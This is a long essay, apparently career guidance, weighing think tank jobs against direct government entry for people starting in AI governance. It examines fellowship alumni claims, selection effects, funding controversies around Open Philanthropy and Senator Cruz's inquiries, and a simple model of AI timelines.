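GovAI names places its alumni have gone but gives no numbers. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), "many" of that year's graduates had already taken influential jobs. The government employers it lists are the US Department of Commerce, the EU AI Office and the British science and technology ministry. It also lists three think tanks and nonprofits, including RAND, and two industry employers, including Google DeepMind. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions Google DeepMind again, along with the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

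These lists are good evidence that some people move from GovAI into government in more than one country, but poor evidence of how many do. GovAI had 36 fellows in 2024 and named eight employers. One person at each would account for fewer than a quarter of the fellows. For 2025, it named three destinations for 74 fellows, so that list is even weaker evidence of how many went into government.

Some alumni stay in research or leave policy work. GovAI kept three former research scholars on as research fellows, according to the 2025 report. GovAI also says some alumni have founded organizations, such as Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests for AI companies.

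In a June 2026 notice for a part-time course, GovAI (2026) gives a longer list of government bodies, including the National Security Council and the Department of Homeland Security. But the list covers places where "alumni, affiliates, and staff" have experience, and they may have gained that experience before their time at GovAI. A list like this could include Oliver Ritchie, who led a team at the British Treasury before he worked with GovAI.

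Four of the five senior fellows in IAPS's 2025 group had also worked in government before the fellowship. Besides Ritchie, two had been at the US Agency for International Development, and one had spent more than a decade in the US government, including time at the National Security Council. Their biographies were written for the start of the fellowship, so they don't show where anyone went next.

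In GovAI's first comprehensive survey of its fellowship alumni, the average respondent estimated that three months at GovAI had sped up their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. Alumni who valued the program may have been more likely to respond. Respondents also had to guess what they would have done without the fellowship, and nobody has a good way to measure the impact of a career that has barely begun.

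Alumni outcomes also depend on when they are counted. ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, from another AI research fellowship, describes a woman who pursued opportunities with the United Nations and the US government after the fellowship, then became a research scholar at GovAI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Depending on the year, she could count as a success for the route into government, a think tank researcher, or a company employee.

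### Horizon's 90 percent

The Horizon Fellowship makes the most specific claim. In its call for the 2027 cohort, reprinted by Binghamton University, it says that over 90% of alumni "have transitioned to full-time roles in policy and government". It made nearly the same claim in its call for the previous cohort (*2026 Horizon Fellowship*).

An AI-written summary for an effective altruism website, also titled *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, changes this to "full-time government roles". That is a much narrower category, since policy jobs also include those at think tanks, at advocacy groups and on AI companies' policy teams. Neither of Horizon's calls defines "policy", but the program places people at think tanks, so the figure probably includes think tank jobs.

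Suppose that 50 fellows finish the program and 45 of them go on to jobs in policy or government. Horizon could truthfully advertise a 90% rate in each of these cases:

| Later job | Mostly government | Evenly split | Mostly outside government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| Policy job outside government | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| Anything else | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Share in government | 80% | 50% | 20% |

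Even the first column wouldn't show that think tank placements lead into government, because many fellows start in government. Suppose Horizon places 30 of the 50 fellows in government offices and 20 at think tanks. If 28 of the first group stay in government and 17 of the second stay at think tanks, the rate is again 90%, but nobody has moved from a think tank into government.

Some people stay at the think tank where they started, while others use it as a step into government. Adrian Thinnyun was a Horizon junior fellow at CSET, according to a profile copied by Flashes, an app for the social network Bluesky, and CSET now lists him as a data research analyst. Georgetown University's *Alumni Profiles* reports that Brian O'Neil, who finished a master's degree in biological threats in 2025, planned to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and then move to a placement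 in the executive branch. His plan is close to the path that supporters of the stepping-stone view describe, although the fellowship arranged both placements.

Horizon's other figures don't settle the question either, because none of them gives the share of alumni in government. According to the 2025 call, 100% of alumni went on to policy and public service positions "or to graduate programs". One of its examples is the graduate school at RAND, where a student would still be at a think tank. In a recruitment notice, the Horizon Institute for Public Service says only that "a large majority" stay in policy and public service careers. These statements can all be true, since they use different categories and perhaps different dates.

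Horizon advertised a 100% placement rate in 2025 and a "nearly 100%" rate of matching fellows with hosts in 2026. These rates cover only getting into the fellowship job, for which Horizon pays the salary. Getting a later job is a harder test, because the employer then has to pay the salary itself.

*Horizon Institute for Public Service* is an outside view, though it comes from Founders Pledge, which recommends charities to donors. The several current and former fellows Founders Pledge interviewed all said that Horizon had affected their decision to enter public service and that they planned to continue. Founders Pledge also reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship so far had stayed in policy or public service. But it thought it was too early to judge confidently how the program affects careers, because it had counted just over 50 placements and people usually need longer than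 a year or two to show whether they will stay in government.

### Former staff at CSET

CSET would be a better test than a fellowship because its researchers hold ordinary think tank jobs. But its team page lists only current staff and affiliates, and the separate biographies it keeps of some former staff are too patchy for a reliable count.

Seven biographies show how hard it is to trace where people go afterwards. Only one clearly gives a later government position, for Schuyler Moore, a former research analyst. CSET's *Emily S. Weinstein* says that a former research fellow became the center's "Commerce Department Fellow", which suggests a placement at the department but doesn't describe one. CSET's *Malak Alseaf* says that a student analyst went on to use AI in media production. Another student analyst was still working on a bachelor's degree when CSET wrote his biography.

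The other three biographies give no later job. CSET's *Alexandra Vreeman* covers a communications specialist's earlier work and education. CSET's *Lynne Weil* describes a director of external affairs who had spent a dozen years on Capitol Hill and four in the executive branch before she joined. The third, of Saif Khan, does not mention his later move to the White House.

By a literal count, therefore, one of the seven people later had a government job. The count rises to three if Weinstein's title meant work at the department and if other sources fill the gap for Khan. Neither count is an estimate for CSET as a whole, because the sample is small and not random, two of the people were students on short placements, and CSET seems to stop updating most biographies around the time someone leaves.

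A count of former staff also misses people who stay. Luke Koslosky was a research analyst in the profiles copied by Flashes and is now a senior research analyst at CSET. Jack Corrigan's profile mentioned plans to attend the University of Michigan's law school, and CSET now lists him as a non-resident fellow. The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, describes similar careers in *Junior Fellowship Alumni*. It says former junior fellows have stayed, moved to other think tanks, joined the government or gone to graduate school, but not how many did each.

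### The well-known careers

Supporters of this route most often have Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan in mind. All three worked at CSET and then in the Biden White House, but none was at the start of his career.

Matheny had already run the intelligence community's research agency when he founded CSET. His time at CSET may have helped him return to government at a higher level, but he didn't need a think tank to get in. Chhabra's career looks like the revolving door between government and think tanks. He had worked on the National Security Council staff under President Obama, and as a speechwriter at the Pentagon, before he became a senior fellow at CSET. He then went back to the council as senior director for technology.

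Other early leaders at CSET had similar backgrounds. Dewey Murdick, who later succeeded Matheny, had been deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security, according to a biography in LittleSis' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Georgetown University*.

According to AbeBooks' author biography, *Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan was a Georgetown professor and a senior faculty fellow at CSET before serving in the White House from 2021 to 2025, including as special advisor on AI. He is now a professor at Johns Hopkins. He had published a book on cybersecurity with Oxford University Press in 2017, two years before CSET opened. CSET probably brought him closer to Matheny and Chhabra, and to debates about AI policy. But with his doctorate, professorship and book, he might well have been appointed without having worked there.

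Khan's career is better evidence for the stepping-stone view. CSET describes him as a lawyer with a decade of experience in intellectual property and two degrees in physics, and mentions no earlier government job. At CSET he wrote about semiconductor supply chains. He then worked on semiconductors and AI at the National Security Council, became an adviser to the Secretary of Commerce, and advised the House committee on China, according to *Saif Khan*, his biography at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Saif Khan; Senior Advisor to the Secretary for Critical and Emerging Technologies* confirms that he worked for the secretary.

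Khan's job at CSET probably helped him get to the National Security Council. His research was on the subject that the White House wanted to work on, and the head of CSET went there at the same time. His background in intellectual property law alone is unlikely to have gotten him the job. His path is difficult to copy, since he had ten years of professional experience and happened to be at CSET when a new administration was hiring.

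Moore was closer to the 24-year-old wondering where to apply. According to her CSET biography, *Schuyler Moore*, she went from a research analyst's job to a fellowship at the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, while still studying for a master's degree. But she had also been a senior analyst at a defense consulting firm and had worked with the US Embassy in Rome and the National Defense University. Her Harvard degree, the consulting job or the earlier government contacts might have been enough to get her the fellowship.

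So the three famous careers offer little evidence of what a think tank does for a newcomer. Khan's and Moore's offer more, but two successes can't show how often others succeed.

### Selection effects

Moore's biography raises the problem of a selection effect in every figure above. Think tanks and fellowships choose people who already have good prospects and might have done well anywhere, so a difference that seems to come from the job comes partly from who got it.

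GovAI took 36 fellows from 9,700 applicants in 2024, or about one in 270. It had 670 applicants a year earlier. It selects for research ability and knowledge of AI, which government employers also want. Applicants also select themselves. People who apply to Horizon already find public service attractive, so a high share of its alumni in policy partly reflects what they wanted before they applied.

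Selection can make a program look much more effective than it is. Suppose that 60% of a program's fellows are in government five years later, compared with 50% of the rejected applicants who were nearly as strong and 10% of all rejected applicants. The program probably raised the fellows' chances by about 10 percentage points. The gap between fellows and all rejected applicants is 50 points, but selection probably accounts for most of the other 40.

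Alumni lists are also selective, because organizations choose whom to mention. *Center Alumni Tapped to Serve the Nation* (2021), from Harvard's Belfer Center, names more than a dozen people who joined the Biden administration. One of them, Samantha Power, had already been Obama's ambassador to the United Nations.

Selection can also lower the share of alumni who go into government. A think tank may attract people who prefer research, and they would be less likely to become officials whatever the job taught them. A low share therefore wouldn't prove that the job did little to help the few who wanted to enter government.

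### A study that could separate the two

The most informative study would start with the finalists for a program. Before anyone knew who had been selected, researchers would record each finalist's test scores, experience, citizenship and previous government work, and ask whether they wanted a government career. If the organization had more good finalists than places, it could draw lots among those it rated equally. Any earlier differences between those who won a place and those who didn't would then be due to chance.

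Most employers would be reluctant to hire by lottery, so the next best comparison is between applicants just above and just below the cutoff. Somebody ranked 36th is probably much like somebody ranked 37th, even if the first person on the list is very different from the last.

The researchers would then have to follow everyone, including people who turned down an offer or left early. They could check in after one, three, five and ten years, contacting people directly so as not to miss those who had removed the position from LinkedIn. They would record government, think tank and company jobs separately, along with each job's level and how long the person stayed. They should also compare people who finished in the same year, because hiring conditions change. A fellow who finished in early 2025 faced a federal hiring freeze, while one who finished four years earlier could apply to a new administration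 with thousands of posts to fill.

One year of one program would be too small a sample. If researchers compared 36 fellows with 36 near misses, and about 40% of all 72 ended up in government, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 23 percentage points. The study could easily miss an effect of 10 or 15 points. With 74 people in each group, the margin would be about 16 points, and with five cohorts of that size it would be about seven.

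Clay's data also suggest that people who narrowly miss a place at GovAI may go to ERA, IAPS or Talos instead. The study would then be comparing GovAI fellows with rejected finalists, some of whom had done another fellowship, so it would understate the benefit of doing a fellowship rather than none. Applicants could still learn from it how much they lose if they have to take their second choice.

None of this would compare a think tank job with going straight into government. Horizon is in the best position to make that comparison, because it selects and trains all its fellows in the same way, then places them in the executive branch, Congress or think tanks. It could publish a table of fellows' jobs two years later, grouped by original placement, to show how many think tank fellows had moved into government and how many government fellows had stayed.

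The comparison would be imperfect because fellows choose their own track, and those who choose a think tank may be less interested in government work. Horizon would have to leave out junior fellows, since they can go only to think tanks, and combine several cohorts so that readers couldn't identify individuals. But it presumably has most of the information already, since it claims that over 90% of its alumni are in policy and government.

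## What credibility with governments rests on, and how it is lost

Supporters of think tank jobs say the work earns a researcher credibility with officials, whether or not a government post follows. Officials will read a credible researcher's memo, believe it, and use it without checking every line. They seem to trust researchers who are accurate and discreet, help with questions officials already have, work at a respected institution, and appear independent. Money and party ties mostly damage the appearance of independence, but they can also hurt the credibility of people whose work was accurate and useful.

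### Why officials trust some outsiders

Usefulness probably comes first, since an official who doesn't need the research will never find out how good it is. Moss, who helped design the DFC, says in *How to shape policy from outside government* that outsiders gain credibility by finding a problem that officials can't solve or even talk about, and starting to work on it. Long before he makes an idea public, he asks officials what they think. They usually tell him it will never work and give a couple of reasons, and he returns with answers. After several rounds a skeptic may become an ally, and by then the idea has often changed too.

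Accuracy matters because an official who repeats a researcher's number in a meeting risks their own reputation. But a researcher doesn't have to be the leading expert. Moss works on nuclear power and says he knows nothing about nuclear engineering, though he knows many people who do. He thinks people who consider themselves the world's expert are unlikely to change policy, because they lack the political context and won't see a modest improvement as success. He looks for humility when hiring. If officials also value humility, a new researcher can gain their trust by admitting what they don't know and finding out quickly.

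Discretion takes longer to demonstrate. Moss warns that a researcher who damages a relationship by being too public will lose that contact for good. He admits that he has sometimes revealed too much and sometimes been needlessly discreet. None of this advice seems specific to his field, development and energy, though he is only one practitioner.

An institution's name matters most when an official has never met the researcher, because it suggests that other people have checked the work. Matheny told Congress in written testimony that RAND reviews its publications for quality, screens projects for conflicts of interest, and discloses who paid for its published research.

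Independence is the hardest quality to prove. Officials want to know whether a researcher would have reached the same conclusion if the funder disliked it. Nobody can observe this, so officials and critics look at donors, past employers and friends, which can make even an honest researcher look compromised.

A private memo keeps an official's trust, but it may look like hidden influence to people who learn about it later. RAND's disclosures about published research, for instance, reveal little about its staff's private advice. Much of the dispute over philanthropic money in AI policy has been about such advice.

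### The 2023 reports on Horizon and RAND

The dispute began in October 2023, when Politico reported on AI fellows whom Horizon had placed in Washington with money from Open Philanthropy. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized the findings for Fortune. More than a dozen fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and his three main allies in it each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on plans to license AI.

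Critics inferred from those documented placements that the fellows were steering Congress toward the long-term risks of AI and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. Lazzaro wrote that Silicon Valley was trying to sway officials "quietly from the inside". A placement shows that a fellow had access, but not what the fellow argued for or whether the senator listened. It doesn't show loyalty to one party either, since two of Schumer's three allies were Republicans. Horizon responds to this kind of criticism by saying that the host office directs each fellow's work.

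Many of the organizations in the dispute had links to effective altruism, a movement that began with causes such as global poverty and animal welfare and later focused more on the risk of an AI catastrophe. A week after the Politico report, Matsakis (2023) described several new AI think tanks in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* and traced most of them to the movement. She reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models.

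By then, people in the field had reason to avoid the effective altruism label, because police had arrested Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors, on fraud charges the year before. Daniel Colson, who ran the new Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, was trying to distance himself from the movement, but Matsakis found that he had once helped lead a project to start effective altruism groups at every college. Eric Gastfriend was paying for his own organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, but Matsakis still linked him to the movement through a student group he had co-founded at Harvard. So turning down Open Philanthropy's money does not always protect an organization from being associated with effective altruism.

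In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on October 30, especially for Section 4. That section required developers of certain powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. Matheny had also told an internal RAND meeting in October that RAND's analyses "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

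RAND had also received a lot of money from Open Philanthropy that year. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a gift of $5.5 million, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another of $10.5 million in October, the month of the order. Good Ventures is the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main funders, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Matheny could spend both gifts as he chose. He put the money into a technology policy training program and a research fund, and used part of the larger gift for RAND's graduate school and a center for research on China.

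RAND took the money and helped with the order, and critics inferred that the money explained the help. But officials might well have asked for RAND's advice anyway, because it has advised the government since the 1940s and Matheny had worked in the same White House until 2022.

RAND has never described its role as large. A spokesperson said at the time that it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025, RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers had provided technical expertise on request. That fits what Matheny told the internal meeting if he left the work to his staff. "Initial recommendations", "technical expertise" and "substantial" drafts could all describe the same documents. Without seeing the drafts, outsiders cannot tell how much of the final text came from RAND.

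### Senator Cruz's letters

After the press reports, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in July 2024 to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation, and the Commerce and Transportation Departments to ask about their use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he suspected that agencies had borrowed staff from outside because they had completed more than 100 tasks under Biden's order after hiring only 150 people for AI work. He also pointed out that agencies don't have to report these assignments to OPM, which makes them hard for the public to trace.

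Cruz cited a report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce Departments, and argued that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Cruz asked for details of anyone the agencies had brought in this way to carry out the order. His complaint about transparency was reasonable, but his conclusion went much further. Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic gave him a financial interest in AI policy and therefore a potential conflict of interest, but it doesn't make his philanthropy part of the industry.

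In a letter to Matheny on September 13, 2024, Cruz asserted that RAND had an "outsized role" in the executive order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Besides the Politico report, he cited six policy recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023. Cruz found all six in the order. The overlap fits his claim, but the testimony came less than six weeks before Biden signed, when drafting was presumably well under way. RAND may have influenced the order, or its official may have recommended things that the White House already planned to do.

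Cruz also listed personal connections. He wrote that Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, citing a year-old company announcement, and that an adjunct researcher at RAND had served on OpenAI's board. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although its money came mainly from one couple. He also accused RAND of helping the administration censor social media, mainly because it had contracts from the Department of Homeland Security to study misinformation, which is not evidence that it censored anyone.

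The letter shows how party conflict can reach individual researchers. Cruz asked RAND to identify every employee, fellow and contractor who had worked on the order or advised the government about it, which could have included an assistant who briefly helped check a draft. He also asked for the names of former federal employees whom RAND had hired since the order, and of anyone at RAND whom another organization had paid for their work there.

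In November 2024, Cruz turned to GovAI and asked the Justice Department whether the British organization should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires some foreign organizations to disclose their political activities in the United States. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he accused GovAI of lobbying lawmakers and officials. FedScoop reported that he also pointed to a conference it had planned to hold in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. Think tanks routinely organize conferences and talk to officials, but Cruz was asking whether a British one had to register first. The Justice Department had not found that GovAI broke the law.

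Like Open Philanthropy's funding, government grants can cause trouble, because a grant that looks nonpartisan when an organization accepts it can look partisan after the next election. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* describes a later inquiry in which Cruz questioned grants that the Future of Privacy Forum had received from two federal agencies under Biden. He objected to the group's work on bias in AI and to what he called its AI "safety" agenda.

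### The Washington Examiner's articles

The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, revived the subject in autumn 2025 with an article on Horizon. It counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as placements at the White House and the Defense and Commerce Departments. It also reported that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to start and that Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023.

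The Washington Examiner suggested that the fellows had advanced policies that effective altruists favor, especially controls on chip exports to China. Its best evidence came from Horizon's own profiles of two fellows. One had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau in charge of them. Both then received offers to stay in government.

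The evidence about legislation was weaker. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a fellow and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. His office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. Many Republicans worried about China support such measures without any help from Horizon, so the fellow may have had nothing to do with the bill.

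Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that placing fellows in jobs where they work on policies their funders care about is a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum", and that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. A person close to Horizon added that some fellows are skeptical of effective altruism, and a few have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

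These replies don't fully answer Stretton. A donor can affect policy without instructing fellows, because paying for more AI specialists in Congress changes which subjects get attention. But congressional offices choose which fellows to take and can ignore their advice.

In April 2026, the Examiner published an article about CSET based on government records of how Matheny had borrowed Buchanan for the Biden White House. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Under this arrangement, unlike Horizon's, taxpayers paid for Buchanan's time.

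The Washington Examiner presented this alongside the facts that Open Philanthropy was supplying almost all of CSET's money and that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, about when the two men entered the administration. Buchanan then helped design the chip export controls, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. Anthropic's support for the controls in 2025 is poor evidence of why Buchanan worked on them years earlier, though the article's headline and opening suggest a connection. The Examiner cautioned that the ties did not mean that CSET or its donors had dictated anyone's views, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

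Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He said he had worked there on leave from his Georgetown professorship, and noted that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but reported none. It also reported that Moskovitz had moved his Anthropic stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

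This reporting showed that a small number of people were connected by money, jobs and friendships, and that some of them had worked on the same policies. None of it showed that a funder told a researcher or an official what to recommend. Officials could see an ordinary professional network or an organized campaign, depending on whether they already trusted the people involved.

### AI officials since 2025

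Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office in January 2025. For his most prominent AI posts, he chose people with backgrounds in business and his first administration. David Sacks, an investor, became special adviser for AI and crypto (Fortune, 2025). Michael Kratsios became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). He had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s science adviser pick pivots agenda’s focus away from climate* (2025) reported that Kratsios had extensive experience in AI, though his only degree was a bachelor's in political science.

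At lower levels, the administration has recruited many of its technologists through the Tech Force, which the Revolving Door Project says Kratsios led. It expects the recruits to come from companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. Under Biden, by contrast, a group of CSET researchers entered the White House.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many AI officials since 2025 came from think tanks, or from which ones. The best clue comes from an AI policy workshop that Horizon ran for 42 people in 2025. Harvard FAS Career Services' *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* lists some participants who now work at or have affiliations with OSTP, the federal AI testing center and the House committee on China, and others at the Heritage Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), all three on the right. The list gives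 no numbers, and because it covers only where people went after a three-day event, it doesn't show whether any official came from one of those think tanks.

Party ties are a risk for individuals as well as institutions. A researcher who has written in favor of Biden's order may struggle to answer the federal application question about advancing the current president's executive orders. Someone from Heritage could face the same suspicion under a Democratic president. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing an employer that lets them publish under their own names and disagree with both parties.

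The administration's policy has changed since then. In May 2026, the federal testing center announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations (Fortune, 2026). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that officials were also considering a formal government review of new models. Cruz had criticized RAND over the section of Biden's order that required companies to share safety test results with the government.

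So officials may want an idea again even after they have rejected the people associated with it. This should encourage researchers who know how to test AI models, since an administration of either party may need that skill. But there is no evidence that Trump's officials went back to RAND for advice, and they may prefer to get it from companies.

### How the organizations have responded

Several organizations now deliberately work with both parties. GovAI describes its Washington fellowship as "committed to intellectual diversity and bipartisanship" and says its alumni, affiliates and staff have experience at Heritage and FAI as well as CSET and RAND. GovAI calls itself a 501(c)(3) think tank. Its American charitable status may make it look less foreign to a senator like Cruz, although it doesn't present this as a response to him.

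Horizon has gone further by jointly organizing an AI policy workshop with FAI, a conservative think tank, for August 21 to 23, 2026, with travel and accommodation paid for. The announcement listed topics including export controls, government use of AI, free speech and child protection online, but didn't mention catastrophic risk. It also said that many past participants had gone on to other programs, including FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. A Republican office might trust a fellow more after seeing that FAI was willing to work with Horizon.

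These steps address concerns about partisanship better than concerns about funding. RAND continued to accept Open Philanthropy's support, including $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). Open Philanthropy has also given $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. CSET, by contrast, reported other large donors for 2025. Open Philanthropy's new name, Coefficient Giving, is unlikely to change many critics' minds, because Moskovitz and Tuna are still closely associated with it.

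An organization could do more to protect its credibility by publishing rules that prevent donors from influencing its findings, and by naming the government offices it advised on a policy once that policy is public. Few think tanks are likely to name the offices, because doing so would make some officials less willing to ask for help.

### The researcher's credibility and the institution's

Trust based on accuracy, usefulness and discretion belongs mostly to the individual researcher. Moss kept his contacts as he moved between think tanks and the State Department. Funders seem to see credibility the same way. Open Philanthropy said it gave RAND $5.5 million partly because it was impressed with Matheny's earlier work, and it gave a similar reason when it first funded CSET.

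An institution's name can help or harm a junior researcher more than a famous expert, because the junior researcher has little else to show an official. Buchanan could answer his critics by pointing to a long career, which an assistant in a first job doesn't have. People at the start of their careers therefore have more reason to ask who funds an employer and which politicians distrust it.

A researcher's credibility with political appointees often doesn't survive a change of administration, because the appointees leave. They may still take the researcher's calls after moving to a think tank or a company, but they can no longer approve government decisions. Their successors may even hold the friendship against the researcher. The DFC proposal survived such a change partly because Moss and Leo had allies in both parties.

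Civil servants usually stay, so their trust should last longer. But they take direction from the new appointees, and may hesitate to cite an organization their bosses dislike even if they still read its work. The 2025 cuts also removed many of them. The Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, says cuts at agencies responsible for cybersecurity eliminated decades of expertise. A researcher who had spent years earning the trust of one such office might now know nobody there, but would probably still have someone to call if they had divided that time among several agencies and congressional offices.

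## How the time available and personal circumstances change the choice

Earning officials' trust takes years, and some people in AI governance doubt that newcomers have that long. A job that builds influence slowly is of little use if governments make the main decisions on AI soon, but the slow start matters much less if those decisions are a decade away. Citizenship also affects the choice, because a 22-year-old American can apply for jobs that the law closes to a far more experienced foreign researcher.

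### The spread of forecasts

Forecasts made in 2026 for advanced AI range from about two years to several decades. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work) could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed's summary of an interview with him. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) that Jack Clark of Anthropic sees a 60% chance that AI systems will automate AI research by the end of 2028. According to *What to do if you take AGI seriously*, estimates for human-level AI on forecasting sites often cluster around 2031, with very wide ranges. Todd also plans for a scenario in which progress stalls for decades.

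None of these forecasts predicts when governments will make decisions about AI. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd suggests that people ask when their own impact will peak, instead of when a particular kind of AI will arrive. The first question is closer to what a job applicant needs to know. Let H be the number of years between the day a person decides to enter the field and the time governments make the main decisions on AI.

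### A simple comparison

The comparison below is illustrative. It uses one year in a government policy job as its unit, and the values in the last column are assumptions, not estimates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| pG, pT | Chance of getting the government post or the think tank post | Equal |
| dG | Years before the government post starts | 1 |
| dT | Years before the think tank post starts | 0.5 |
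| w | Value of a think tank year, compared with a government year | 0.5, except where the text solves for it |
| q | Chance of moving into government after two years at a think tank | 20%, 50% or 80% |
| g | Value of a year in the more senior post reached that way | 1.5 |

The one-year wait for government is longer than the average federal hire takes, because it allows for failed applications. Each path is worth the chance of getting the post, multiplied by the value of the years left once the job starts:

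- Direct entry: pG × (H − dG)
- Staying at a think tank: pT × w × (H − dT)

Suppose H is 2 and the chances are equal. Direct entry leaves one year in office, worth 1. The think tank job leaves a year and a half, worth 1.5 × w. The two are equal when w is two-thirds, so a think tank year must be worth at least two-thirds of a government year to justify choosing the think tank job.

If H is 5, the applicant gets four years in government or four and a half at the think tank, and the break-even value of w rises to 0.89. If H is 10, it rises to 0.95. The think tank's six-month head start, which matters a lot over two years, hardly matters over ten.

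Government can also have the head start. If a congressional office would hire someone within six months but think tanks would take a year, then with H at 2, a think tank year would have to be worth one and a half government years for the think tank route to match the government one.

Supporters of the stepping-stone view would object that few people plan to stay at a think tank. For someone who tries to move into government after two years, the value is:

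- Moving on: pT × [2w + (H − dT − 2)(qg + (1 − q)w)]

The first term covers the two years at the think tank. The second covers the remaining years, each worth g if the person gets into government and w if not. When H is 2, the time runs out before the person has finished two years, so the path is worth the same as staying.

The next table gives the results before multiplying by the chance of getting the first job.

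| H | Direct entry | Staying | Moving on, q = 20% | Moving on, q = 50% | Moving on, q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 4.75 | 6.25 | 8.5 | 10.75 |

Under these assumptions, a think tank job is worth taking as a stepping stone only if the chance of moving into government (q) is above 70% when H is 5, or about 57% when H is 10. Think tanks don't publish the figures that would show whether q is close to that high. A better second job could make up for a lower q. If q is 50%, each year in that job has to be worth 1.9 ordinary government years when H is 5, and about 1.6 when H is 10.

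The chance of getting the first job matters at every horizon because it multiplies everything else. If a think tank is twice as likely as the government to hire someone, staying there is worth more than direct entry in all three rows, even though each think tank year counts for only half. The delays matter most when H is 2, and q and g matter most when H is 10. An applicant will probably learn more from applying to both kinds of employer than from trying to forecast H more accurately.

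Nobody knows H, so an applicant has to average over several possibilities. *Planning 80,000 hours at the plausible end of the world* sets up a similar calculation for someone choosing between starting technical research immediately and staying in school. If 2, 5 and 10 years are equally likely, direct entry averages 4.7, and moving on averages 4.3 with q at 50% or 5.3 with q at 80%. The ten-year case contributes most of each total because it has more years.

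It is reasonable to give the two-year case extra weight, since few people work on AI policy now and one more may matter more. But with q at 80%, a year of work in that case would have to count more than eight times as much as a year in the other cases for direct entry to come out ahead.

### What the comparison leaves out

The largest omission is probably what people learn about themselves. *The US AI policy landscape* warns that a poor fit often leads to burnout, and recommends think tanks as a place to find out whether policy work is enjoyable. Someone who enters government directly and quits after one miserable year gets 1 year there, not the 9 in the table. But enjoying long research projects is weak evidence of how a person would cope in Congress, where weeks of more than 60 hours are common during sessions. A summer internship in a congressional office would test that better.

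The comparison also treats every year as equally valuable. *Policy career planning in the age of imminent*, an essay from August 2026, argues that a handful of short periods may account for most of a career's impact, and that nobody can reliably predict when they will come. It advises people to work near where such openings occur and to be ready to change plans within months. If impact is concentrated in this way, any one person's result depends far more on luck. The averages don't change much if the openings come at random, because someone who stays in a job twice as long will be there for about twice as many of them.

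A single cutoff date is also artificial. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney expects new capabilities to arrive in uneven bursts that upset old assumptions and coalitions. If governments keep making important decisions after H, work done in those years still has value, which strengthens the case for investing early in skills and contacts.

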